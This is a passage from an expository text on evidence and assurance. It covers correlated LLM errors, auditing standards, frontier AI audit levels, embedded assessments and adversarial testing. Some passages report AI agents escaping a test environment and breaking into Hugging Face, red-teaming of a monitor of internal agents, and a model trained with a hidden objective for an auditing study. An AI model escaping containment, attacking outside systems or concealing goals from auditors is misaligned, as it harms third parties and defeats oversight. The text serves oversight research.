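Similar problems arise when an agency checks whether a photograph or video is genuine. In *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) reviewed methods such as software that detects AI-generated content and watermarks that record where an image came from. They point out that two checks that seem independent may both fail after someone runs the image through a generative model again. They argue that agreement between checks is informative only if the verifier understands how the checks depend on each other, so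 they recommend reporting these dependencies rather than merging the results into one score.

### Panels of language models

Developers often ask several large language models the same question and accept the majority answer. This works well if the models make different mistakes. Researchers test whether they do by looking at questions the models get wrong, because two accurate models will agree on most right answers even if they have nothing else in common.

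Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On a set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company had more errors in common, as did accurate models from different companies.

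Random picking is too low a baseline for how often models share a wrong answer, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrects for this by estimating each option's appeal from the answers of all the other models. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) makes a related correction in a small comparison on 46 hard science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku, which come from rival companies, were both wrong on 15 questions and gave the same wrong answer on 10 of those (67%). The models' general preferences among the options would explain only 31%. These corrections help show why models fail together, but someone who relies on a panel of models has the same problem whether the cause is shared training or a tempting wrong answer.

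A formula from survey statistics converts correlated errors into an effective number of independent models:

effective number = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between models was 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent models. At that correlation, an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only 2.6. The nine agreed unanimously on 319 of 1,000 questions, and 90.9% of these answers were right (odds of 10 to 1). If their errors had been independent, 99.99% would have been right (10,000 to 1). The study used the majority opinion of 100 people as the right answer. People often disagree on these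 questions, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings.

Newer and more accurate models also make correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were each right 91–93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent models would. Adjusting for question difficulty barely changed the correlation on this dataset, and the experiment did not identify the cause.

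| Panel | Task | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 models from 7 families (Kohli) | Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 10 judges: 5 small open models, each with 2 prompts (Hossain and colleagues) | Which response is better | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| 3 leading models from different companies (Hossain and colleagues) | Which response is better | 0.56 | 1.4 |
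| 6 leading and 5 small open models (Hossain and colleagues) | Which response is better | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The mixed panel contained the most independent evidence, because leading and small models rarely made the same mistakes. But its majority vote was right on 91.5% of these questions, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. On a second dataset, the mixed panel was more accurate, at 71.3% to 68.0%. Adding weaker models to increase independence may therefore raise or lower accuracy, so developers need to measure the effect.

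Errors in forecasts are even more correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, which by the same formula makes the three equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. The comparison is rough because the human figures come from earlier research and because any surprising event pushes all sensible forecasters' errors in the same direction.

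*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote among 15 models was less accurate than the best single model, with 84.3% of questions correct versus 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but there was no way to tell from the vote which one. When models failed, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

Asking one model repeatedly provides even weaker corroboration. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) took nine wrong answers from a DeepSeek model and generated three more answers to each question. In four of the nine cases, all three new answers repeated the mistake.

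Agreement between models can still be a useful check. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) argues that it can outperform models trained to grade each step of a solution. Its panel was unanimous and wrong on six of 198 science questions, and the paper counts four of these (2%) as genuine errors. In all four, the models shared a convention or assumption, such as reporting a chemical quantity per mole. A 2% floor on the error rate may be acceptable for homework help, but by the 1 ÷ f rule it would cap the likelihood ratio of a unanimous verdict at about 50.

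Shared errors affect people most when separate organisations rely on similar models. Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real résumés, where each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. All the firms were filling the same job, so some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable. But an applicant whom the models misjudge cannot count on the next firm to correct the mistake, and 20 rejections are much weaker evidence of unsuitability than they appear.

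### A rule for uncorroborated evidence

Chance and colleagues proposed in 2023 that uncorroborated evidence should support only lower-risk uses of autonomous systems, such as robots and self-driving cars. Under their scheme, assessors first rate the risk attached to each quality the system needs, such as reliability or security. They then award stars according to the evidence:

- One star: a single assessment method and minimum compliance with standards, for low-risk applications only.
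- Two stars: one or two methods and the recommended level of compliance, for low to moderate risk.
- Three stars: at least two diverse methods and full compliance, for any level of risk.

The second and third levels also require work on how far users trust the system.

Two favourable results corroborate each other only if one could have contradicted the other. A self-driving car might pass a simulation in snow and a track test on dry roads, but these test different conditions, so neither result could have contradicted the other. Chance and colleagues suggest treating such evidence as equivalent to a single source, which is enough only for lower-risk applications but does not mean the car has failed. If no independent method is available, they suggest that the operator carry the risk forward and plan how to reduce it in use.

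The proposal is an outline that nobody appears to have tested, and its top level is too easy to reach. Two diverse methods are enough for any risk, and the scheme doesn't limit what the methods may share. Suppose the benefits vendor tests its fraud software on past cases and also proves mathematically that the software follows its rules. If both methods use the same mistaken definition of who is entitled to a benefit, both will pass software that suspends the wrong people's benefits. Drug regulators who ask for two trials face a similar question about what the trials have in common. A stricter rule would require the assessor to name an error that the first method could miss and show that the second would catch it.

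## Independent verification

An independent verifier checks a claim against the facts instead of against other people's accounts of them. The audit office in the benefits example reinvestigates suspensions itself, so its result doesn't depend on whether the vendor, the neighbouring agency and the university group all relied on the same records.

For an independent check to be useful, the assessor must have no stake in the result, be competent, have direct access to what it is checking, and be free to report what it finds. An assessor that fails just one of these conditions can produce a result that is nearly worthless to the agency.

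### The four conditions

An assessor has a stake if one finding would benefit it more than another, usually because the party under assessment is paying it. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) also lists owning shares in the company, relying on repeat contracts and hoping for a job there. Its cautionary example is Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts.

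An honest assessor must also be competent. Suppose the audit office's staff know benefit law poorly and recognise only half of the wrong suspensions they see. Finding no errors in 299 cases would then rule out error rates of 2 in 100 or more, instead of 1 in 100 or more. To support the vendor's claim, the office would need to find no errors in 598 cases, or use staff who know benefit law better.

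An assessor without direct access can check only what someone else chooses to show it. If the vendor picks the 299 cases and leaves out every suspension that a claimant successfully appealed, the assessor may find no errors even if the true error rate is 10 in 100. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) reserves the lowest of its four ratings for cases where the assessor had too little access to judge. A system that gets this rating for any stage of its development or use also gets it overall.

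Access to the developer's work also differs from access to the system. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, distinguishes confirmatory assessments, which examine how the developer ran its tests and whether the results support its conclusions, from robustness assessments, which apply independent methods. A confirmatory assessment could find a mistake in the benefits vendor's arithmetic but would be less likely to find that the vendor had tested the wrong people.

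Freedom to report matters because readers see only published findings. Suppose the vendor can commission three audits and publish only a favourable one. As in the earlier example, 95% of true claims and 20% of false ones pass each audit, and the audits err independently. Almost every true claim then passes at least once, but so do 49% of false claims (1 − 0.8³). The likelihood ratio of a published pass falls from 4.75 to about 2, so a published pass raises the probability that the claim is true from 50% to 67% instead of 83%. A reader who doesn't know about the other two audits cannot discount the claim for their missing results.

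Assessors often work under restrictions on what they can publish. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's tests of whether a malicious user could retrain the company's gpt-oss-120b model for dangerous purposes. METR discloses at the top of the review that it had signed a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. Readers can take this into account, but they cannot tell whether OpenAI would have approved a harsher review.

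### First, second and third parties

The international standard ISO/IEC 17000 defines three roles in conformity assessment, which means checking whether a product, service or organisation meets stated requirements:

- A first-party assessment is by the person or organisation that provides the thing under assessment, or that is itself under assessment.
- A second-party assessment is by someone with a user's interest in it, such as a customer.
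- A third-party assessment is by someone who is independent of the provider and has no user's interest.

A vendor's test of its own fraud software is a first-party assessment. A benefits agency's test of the software before buying it is a second-party assessment, and a test by an audit office is a third-party assessment. Once the agency starts suspending payments, it is the provider of those decisions, so its own review of them is a first-party assessment, even though it didn't write the software. A customer's interests may also differ from those of the people it makes decisions about. For example, an agency under pressure to cut fraud may worry more about fraud the software misses than about families who wrongly lose money.

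The three roles describe only the assessor's relationship to the provider and the user, not whether the assessor is competent, what it may see or what it may publish.

IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, doesn't ask for a third party in every case. It requires more independence as the safety system becomes more critical. Engineers give each safety function, such as an emergency shutdown, a safety integrity level from 1 to 4. For functions that act only occasionally, level 1 means failing in fewer than 1 in 10 of the cases where the function has to act, and level 4 means fewer than 1 in 10,000. For the stages in which engineers specify and build the system, the minimum is:

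| Safety integrity level | Least independent assessor acceptable |
|---|---|
| 1 | An independent person |
| 2 | An independent person, or an independent department if the design is new or complex |
| 3 | An independent department, or an independent organisation if the design is new or complex |
| 4 | An independent organisation |

One argument for this progression is that testing becomes impractical at the higher levels. To support a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 by testing alone, engineers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure. They therefore have to rely more on judgement about the design, and a colleague's judgement is easier to influence than a count of failures.

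Under the standard, a unit within the same company can count as an "independent organisation" if it has separate management and resources and the right skills. That unit is still a first party under the ISO/IEC 17000 definitions, and it would not qualify for the highest level of independence in Srivastava's R-BED.

### How financial auditors rank evidence

Financial auditors have detailed rules for what to do when the company under audit also supplies most of the evidence. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets these rules for audits of listed companies. The PCAOB's *AS 1105* gives three general rankings:

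- Evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is more reliable than evidence from internal sources alone.
- Evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence it obtains indirectly.
- Original documents are more reliable than copies, scans or other conversions, whose reliability depends on how well someone controlled the conversion.

In a suspension case, these rankings place a letter that a landlord sends directly to the audit office above a scan of the same letter in the agency's files. The scan is usually better evidence than a caseworker's note that "landlord confirms she has left".

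The auditor needs more evidence as the risk of a serious misstatement rises, and auditors formalise this relationship in the audit risk model. Better evidence needs less corroboration, but more evidence of the same poor type does not make up for its quality. Asking the company's staff is never enough by itself to support a conclusion about a control, such as a rule that two people must approve a payment. If two sources conflict, the auditor must do the work needed to resolve the conflict. This rule would have prevented analysts from setting aside the satellite images that contradicted Curveball.

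A new paragraph, .10A, covers electronic information that the company receives from outside sources and gives to the auditor, such as purchase orders or shipping documents. The auditor must find out where the information came from and how the company received, kept and processed it. The auditor must also test whether the company changed the information, or test the company's controls over it. The paragraph applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so it first affects the 2026 audits of companies that use the calendar year.

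The PCAOB made an exception in its *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025), saying it would not insist on separate testing if the auditor concludes there is no more than a remote possibility that someone altered the information in a way that made it unreliable. This saves work on routine documents, but it relies on the auditor's judgement of the client, and a fraud can succeed only if that judgement is wrong. The benefits agency has the same problem if its vendor exports the border records to a spreadsheet and gives that to the auditor, because the vendor could have changed the records even though they came from outside.

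### Limited and reasonable assurance

ISAE 3000, the international standard for audits of matters other than past financial statements, distinguishes two strengths of conclusion by the risk that the auditor is wrong.

For **reasonable assurance**, the auditor does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, and gives a positive opinion, such as "In our opinion, at most 1 in 100 suspensions was wrong." This assurance is high but not a guarantee. For **limited assurance**, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk and gives a negative conclusion, such as "Nothing has come to our attention to suggest that more than 1 in 100 suspensions was wrong."

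The two sentences look similar, but the second can be true just because the auditor examined very little. An agency that sets a minimum should therefore ask for both the type of assurance and the amount of work behind it.

### Wirecard's bank confirmations

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion in cash, about a quarter of its total assets, probably did not exist. The accounting firm EY had approved its accounts for about a decade. Wirecard had said that trustees held the money in bank accounts in Asia, so outside parties could confirm the balances. EY also had documents that appeared to confirm them.

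The Financial Times reported in June 2020 that EY had not asked a Singapore bank directly whether it held large sums for Wirecard for the years 2016 to 2018. EY had relied instead on documents and screenshots from a trustee and from Wirecard itself. Wirecard later said the money was at two banks in the Philippines. Both banks replied that Wirecard was not a client and that the documents showing its accounts were forgeries. The Philippine central bank said none of the money had entered the country's financial system.

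Outside confirmation was not enough, because Wirecard or its associates could influence what reached the auditor. *AS 1105* did not govern this German audit, but it defines a confirmation as a written response that goes directly from the confirming party to the auditor, and that direct link was missing here. A screenshot from the company doesn't meet this definition, because the bank didn't send it to the auditor. A response from a trustee who works with the company isn't much better, since he may be part of the fraud.

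Direct contact with the bank can also fail, because an accomplice can answer a telephone number supplied by the company, or a real bank employee can take a bribe. An auditor can reduce these risks by finding the bank's contact details independently, writing to a department that handles confirmations, and asking for part of the money to be transferred to an account at a different bank. The transfer helps because forging a letter confirming that €1.9 billion exists is much easier than moving the money.

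EY said that the fraud was elaborate and that even extensive audits may not uncover collusion, but Germany's audit regulator concluded that EY had breached its duties. In 2023 it fined the firm €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of companies of public interest, such as listed companies and banks. EY was a third party under ISO/IEC 17000 and had many competent staff. But Wirecard paid EY, and EY either lacked direct access to crucial evidence or did not insist on it.

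### Changing who chooses and pays the auditor

The Indian state of Gujarat required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each factory hired its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a field experiment there that tested whether auditors report more truthfully when the companies they audit no longer choose and pay them.

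The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. One group kept the existing system. For the other, the researchers made several changes:

- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Separate technical teams repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

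Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (fine particles in smoke), but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many auditors had reported readings just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a pollution reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so replacing bad auditors with good ones does not explain all of the gain.

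These figures give a rough estimate of how informative an audit was. In the existing system, 41% of factories met the particulate limit, but auditors reported that 93% did. Even if every compliant factory passed, about 88% of the others passed too (52 ÷ 59). The likelihood ratio of a favourable report was therefore at most 1.13, close to the 1.11 for the benefits vendor's sales document. At that ratio, a favourable report raised the probability that a factory complied from 41% to 44%. If the 80% reduction, which covers several pollutants, applied equally to particulates, the ratio would rise to about 5.7 and the probability to 80%.

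The factories' emissions also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the drop came from the factories that had polluted most, which faced the heaviest penalties once the regulator could see their true readings.

Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. For instance, random assignment might do little without the repeat measurements, since a lazy auditor could still invent its readings. Pollution is also fairly easy to measure again, because a second team can put an instrument in the same chimney. Similarly, the benefits agency can have a second caseworker reinvestigate the same suspension. An assessor's interviews with engineers about a company's safety culture are much harder to check this way.

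### Four assurance levels for AI developers

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and colleagues, adapts these ideas to companies that build the most capable AI models. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust. The auditor accepts most of what the company says at the lowest level, but at the highest it assumes that the company may be trying to deceive it.

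Black-box access lets the auditor give a model inputs and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of how the system works, and white-box access gives a full view. A training run is the process a developer uses to create a model or change its abilities.

| Level | Duration | Access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Estimated cost | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
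| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, obvious gaps between policy and documents | Abilities that take skill to elicit, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 | Achievable now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, samples of logs, decision records, staff interviews | Negligence, cherry-picked test results, policies that staff don't follow | Problems outside the sample, long-running concealment, secret training runs | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
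| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Most concealment, undisclosed major training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, several audit teams, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion, unknown flaws in cryptography | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

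The cost estimates are very rough, and the dates for the top two levels assumed large investments soon after January. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them.

What an auditor can conclude depends on the level. A typical conclusion at AAL-1 is that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This is phrased in the negative, as limited assurance conclusions are. At AAL-2, the auditor can say that it reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure, but the company could still have a second system that the auditor never saw. Only AAL-3 and above would give the auditor enough information about computing use to rule out large undisclosed training runs.

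A model's behaviour can change when its developer adds a tool or relaxes a filter, so *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that a certificate lapse or drop a level when the facts behind it change. The benefits agency needs a similar rule for new versions of its fraud software.

No experiment like Gujarat's appears to have tested whether an AAL-2 audit catches more false claims than an AAL-1 audit. It plausibly would, given the auditors' greater access, but how many more is unknown.

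### Assessments since January 2026

Outside assessors have since begun to work inside AI companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first such assessment, in which one METR employee spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. The assessment found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

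In July and August, the non-profits METR and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that this grew to six days over three visits, and that the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had noticed gaps. They could not query the model involved. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's.

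OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that assessors would get "employee-like access". OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of these agreements.

| Assessment | Time | Access | Main limits |
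|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | 3 weeks, one person | Part of the system that monitors internal agents | Narrow scope |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | 6 days | Transcripts from the Hugging Face attack | No access to query the model; OpenAI redacted non-public information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | 4 months, six people | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | Can publish what staff say only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently |
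| Transluce at OpenAI | 6 weeks from early December | A few models, selected alignment tests, many transcripts | Cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

METR will also examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI acknowledges that this scope is narrower than METR had proposed. The fourth organisation, Goodfire, will analyse models' inner workings during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, which makes its work closer to a technical service than to an audit.

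No assessor appears to have assigned its work an AAL. The two completed assessments were too short and narrow for AAL-2, although the assessors saw internal material that an AAL-1 audit might not include. Apollo's comes closest to AAL-2 in length and access. But an AAL-2 auditor would also examine decision records and interview staff across several departments to check whether the company follows its own rules. The newsletter writer thezvi observes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four agreements covers this.

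Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal messages and that the company approves in advance which employees they may talk to. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for such assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. An auditor who can interview only approved staff may well learn a lot about the models but will have difficulty discovering what the company would rather hide.

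### Capture, secrecy, cost and the supply of auditors

Critics worry that assessors will become too close to the companies that pay them. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that lead auditors hold no direct shares in the companies they audit, that staff wait before moving between auditors and developers, and that no client provide too much of an auditor's income. In financial auditing, the limit on income from one client is typically 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Such a limit would be hard to meet in frontier AI. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) lists six companies that signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House in September. An auditor that worked only for those six and charged them equal fees would earn about 17% of its fees from each.

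Removing payment only partly secures an assessor's independence. Transluce accepts no money from OpenAI beyond computing, equipment and workspace, but OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on each request for more access. An assessor that publishes a damning report may not be invited back. METR and Redwood Research stood by their findings on the Hugging Face attack and praised the access they eventually received. Reuters reports that they also acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report.

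The Gujarat reforms dealt with this pressure by no longer letting factories choose their auditors. A regulator or an industry fund could do the same for AI developers, but a voluntary scheme gives nobody that power. A benefits agency is in a stronger position because it can require in the contract that the audit office choose the auditor, draw the sample and publish the result, and it can refuse to buy from a vendor that objects.

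Developers reasonably worry that an assessor who works in their offices may see trade secrets unrelated to the audit, and may later work for a rival. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising assessors, limiting what they can take away and imposing waiting periods before they join a competitor. They point out that nuclear plants, banks and meat producers already admit inspectors. Under their proposal, the developer could redact sensitive information but not unfavourable findings, and the assessor would state whether the redactions affect the conclusions.

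OpenAI's agreements partly provide this. Transluce can say publicly if restrictions significantly affected its conclusions, and an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report. But the ban on publishing results about internal-only models covers the sort of system that attacked Hugging Face, so the public will have to rely on the committee for those models. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before control what they publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do.

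A $1 million audit is a minor expense for a large developer that spends billions on computing, but it could cost more than the software a small supplier sells to a benefits agency. Checking decisions can be much cheaper than examining a whole company. If reinvestigating one suspension takes a day, 299 cases take one person about a year and a half, and the agency can spread that cost over every claimant the software screens. Customers and insurers may also pay for audits or demand them. Brundage expects insurers to move quickly, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. He founded that institute, AVERI, to promote such audits, and several of his co-authors work for organisations that could carry them out, so their proposal also serves their interests.

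The shortage of auditors is harder to fix with money. Illinois's SB 315 will require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, which adds to demand for a small group of specialists. Many of them have worked for the developers or own shares in them. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that accounting firms and specialist laboratories work together under a lead auditor. Former employees of a developer could contribute narrow technical expertise without leading the audit. Strict independence rules reduce the supply of competent people, so for now a regulator may have to accept a weaker guarantee of either independence or competence.

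More auditors would not solve the problem if nobody knows how to do the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that researchers have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems effectively, and that groups of interacting agents are even harder to evaluate. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it is very difficult to ensure that results apply outside the test setting. It is much easier to decide whether a suspended claimant was entitled to her money. Caseworkers and tribunals have long experience of making that decision, and they can make it without understanding how the software works.

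## Adversarial testing

An adversarial tester chooses the conditions for a test and searches for ones in which a claim fails, whereas an independent verifier checks whether the claim holds under stated conditions. In the benefits example, the audit office samples the software's ordinary work, while the testers examine situations where they expect trouble, such as a broken data feed or claimants who share a name.

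Adversarial testing can reveal a fault that sampling misses, but it doesn't measure how often the fault occurs. Suppose that 0.5% of suspensions are wrong on an ordinary day, and testers discover that the figure jumps to 40% whenever the feed from the population register breaks. If the feed breaks on 1 day in 200, about 0.7% of suspensions are wrong overall, so the vendor's claim of at most 1% is still true on average. If it breaks on 1 day in 50, the overall rate is about 1.3% and the claim is false. The testers need the agency's operating records to learn how often the feed breaks. If it breaks on 1 day in 200, the audit office's sample of 299 cases would contain only one or two suspensions from a day when the feed was broken, and the office could easily miss the fault.

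The agency therefore has to settle whether the vendor is promising a limit on the average or a limit that holds even on bad days. A random sample is enough to test the average, but someone has to look for the bad days to test the stronger promise.

### Attacks from inside and repeats from outside

A vendor's own engineers can do adversarial testing, while an outside auditor may only rerun the vendor's tests, as in the confirmatory assessments that the Frontier Model Forum describes. Inside testers often find more, because they know the code and where their colleagues cut corners. But the agency learns only what the vendor passes on. Suppose the vendor's team would find a serious fault 90% of the time, but the vendor reports only half of what the team finds. The agency would then be unaware of a fault 55% of the time, so a clean report has a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ 0.55, or 1.8. Outside testers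 who would find only 60% of faults but report them all would miss 40%, for a ratio of 2.5. If the vendor reported everything, a clean report from its team would have a ratio of 10, the highest of the three.

A vendor can get credit for testing by its internal red team if it gives up control of the findings, for instance by letting an auditor read the team's raw records. An agency's minimum evidence requirement should specify both the testing method and who does the testing.

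### What a clean result is worth

Testers who report that they found no failure may have examined a sound system, or they may have missed something. If d is the chance that they would have found a fault had there been one, and they never report a fault that isn't there, then

likelihood ratio of finding no failure = 1 ÷ (1 − d)

| Chance that the testers would find an existing fault | Likelihood ratio of a clean result | Probability that there is no fault, starting from 50% |
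|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 | 53% |
| 50% | 2 | 67% |
| 90% | 10 | 91% |
| 99% | 100 | 99% |

A clean result from the weakest testers in the table is only as strong as evidence from the vendor's sales document. The chance of finding a fault depends on the testers' skill, time, access and budget, so a reader who knows none of these cannot tell which row applies.

Testers' access to a system can affect what they find. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes an experiment at the AI company Anthropic in which researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to identify it. The three teams with access to the model's internal parameters and training data succeeded. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its replies, failed. Four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from differences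 in skill, but a report from the fourth team that it had found no problems would have misled readers.

Skill and effort in testing matter too, as the record of machine-learning defences shows. Researchers often publish a defence against deliberately misleading inputs, along with tests that it passed. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, 2018) re-examined nine such defences from one leading conference and defeated six completely and a seventh in part. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, 2020) got past all thirteen that they examined. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results for twelve language-model defences, most of which had originally appeared to stop nearly every attack.

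The researchers who built these defences were mostly open about their testing, but they had used standard attacks or only partly tailored an attack to their own defence. A real attacker would study the defence first. Nicholas Carlini co-wrote all three re-examinations, which suggests that finding such weaknesses can depend heavily on a few very skilled testers.

The right budget for an adversarial test depends on what a real attacker stands to gain. If a fraud ring could take £500,000 by learning which claims the benefits software never flags, it might well spend £50,000 to find out. A £5,000 test that finds no weaknesses is weak evidence that the ring would fail.

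An agency can estimate how likely testers are to find faults by planting some. If it secretly adds 20 errors to a copy of the software and the testers find 12, it can estimate that they find about 60% of faults of that kind. The estimate is probably too high, because planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, but it is much better evidence of the testers' skill than a list of their qualifications.

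### How the Common Criteria score an attack

The Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408) give security engineers a detailed system for stating how strong an attacker a product has withstood. This international standard is used to evaluate products such as smart cards, firewalls and operating systems. atsec's *Developer intro to CC* (2024), a guide from a company that carries out these evaluations, explains, quoting the standard, that they exist because many buyers cannot judge a product's security themselves and do not always want to rely solely on the developer's assertions.

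The standard has seven evaluation assurance levels, or EALs. Each level combines requirements for design documents, testing and vulnerability analysis. In the vulnerability analysis, the evaluator looks for weaknesses and tries to exploit them. This analysis has its own scale, from VAN.1 to VAN.5, which sets how strong an attacker the product must resist.

| Level | Name in the standard | Vulnerability analysis | Attacker the product must resist |
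|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | VAN.1 | Basic |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | VAN.2 | Basic |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | VAN.2 | Basic |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | VAN.3 | Enhanced-basic |
| EAL5 | Semiformally designed and tested | VAN.4 | Moderate |
| EAL6 | Semiformally verified design and tested | VAN.5 | High |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | VAN.5 | High |

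Moving from EAL2 to EAL3, or from EAL6 to EAL7, requires the developer to supply better evidence about how it designed and built the product, but the product isn't tested against a stronger attacker. Developers can also add a tougher vulnerability analysis (VAN) to a lower EAL, as many smart-card makers do when they combine EAL4 with VAN.5. For a buyer worried about attack, the VAN number is therefore a better first check than the EAL.

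"Basic" and "high" refer to attack potential, which is the effort an attack takes. The evaluation methodology of the Common Criteria (2022) scores it by adding points for five factors. The last two columns of this table show the scores for a hypothetical attack, first when an expert discovers it and then after someone publishes a free tool that carries it out.

| Factor | Points | Discovery | With the free tool |
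|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for up to a week, 4 for up to a month, rising to 19 for more than six months | Three weeks: 4 | Three days: 1 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 | Restricted: 3 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited access 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
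| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several kinds of bespoke 9 | Specialised: 4 | Standard: 0 |
| **Total** | | **18** | **5** |

A total of 0 to 9 counts as basic, 10 to 13 as enhanced-basic, 14 to 19 as moderate, 20 to 24 as high, and anything above 24 as beyond high. A product fails if any attack within the range it claims to resist succeeds. The hypothetical attack scores 18 when it is first discovered, so a product vulnerable to it can still pass at VAN.1 to VAN.3, but not at VAN.4 or VAN.5. Once the tool is public, the same weakness scores 5 and the product fails at every level. A certificate based on attack potential can therefore go out of date as attackers improve, even if the product's code hasn't changed.

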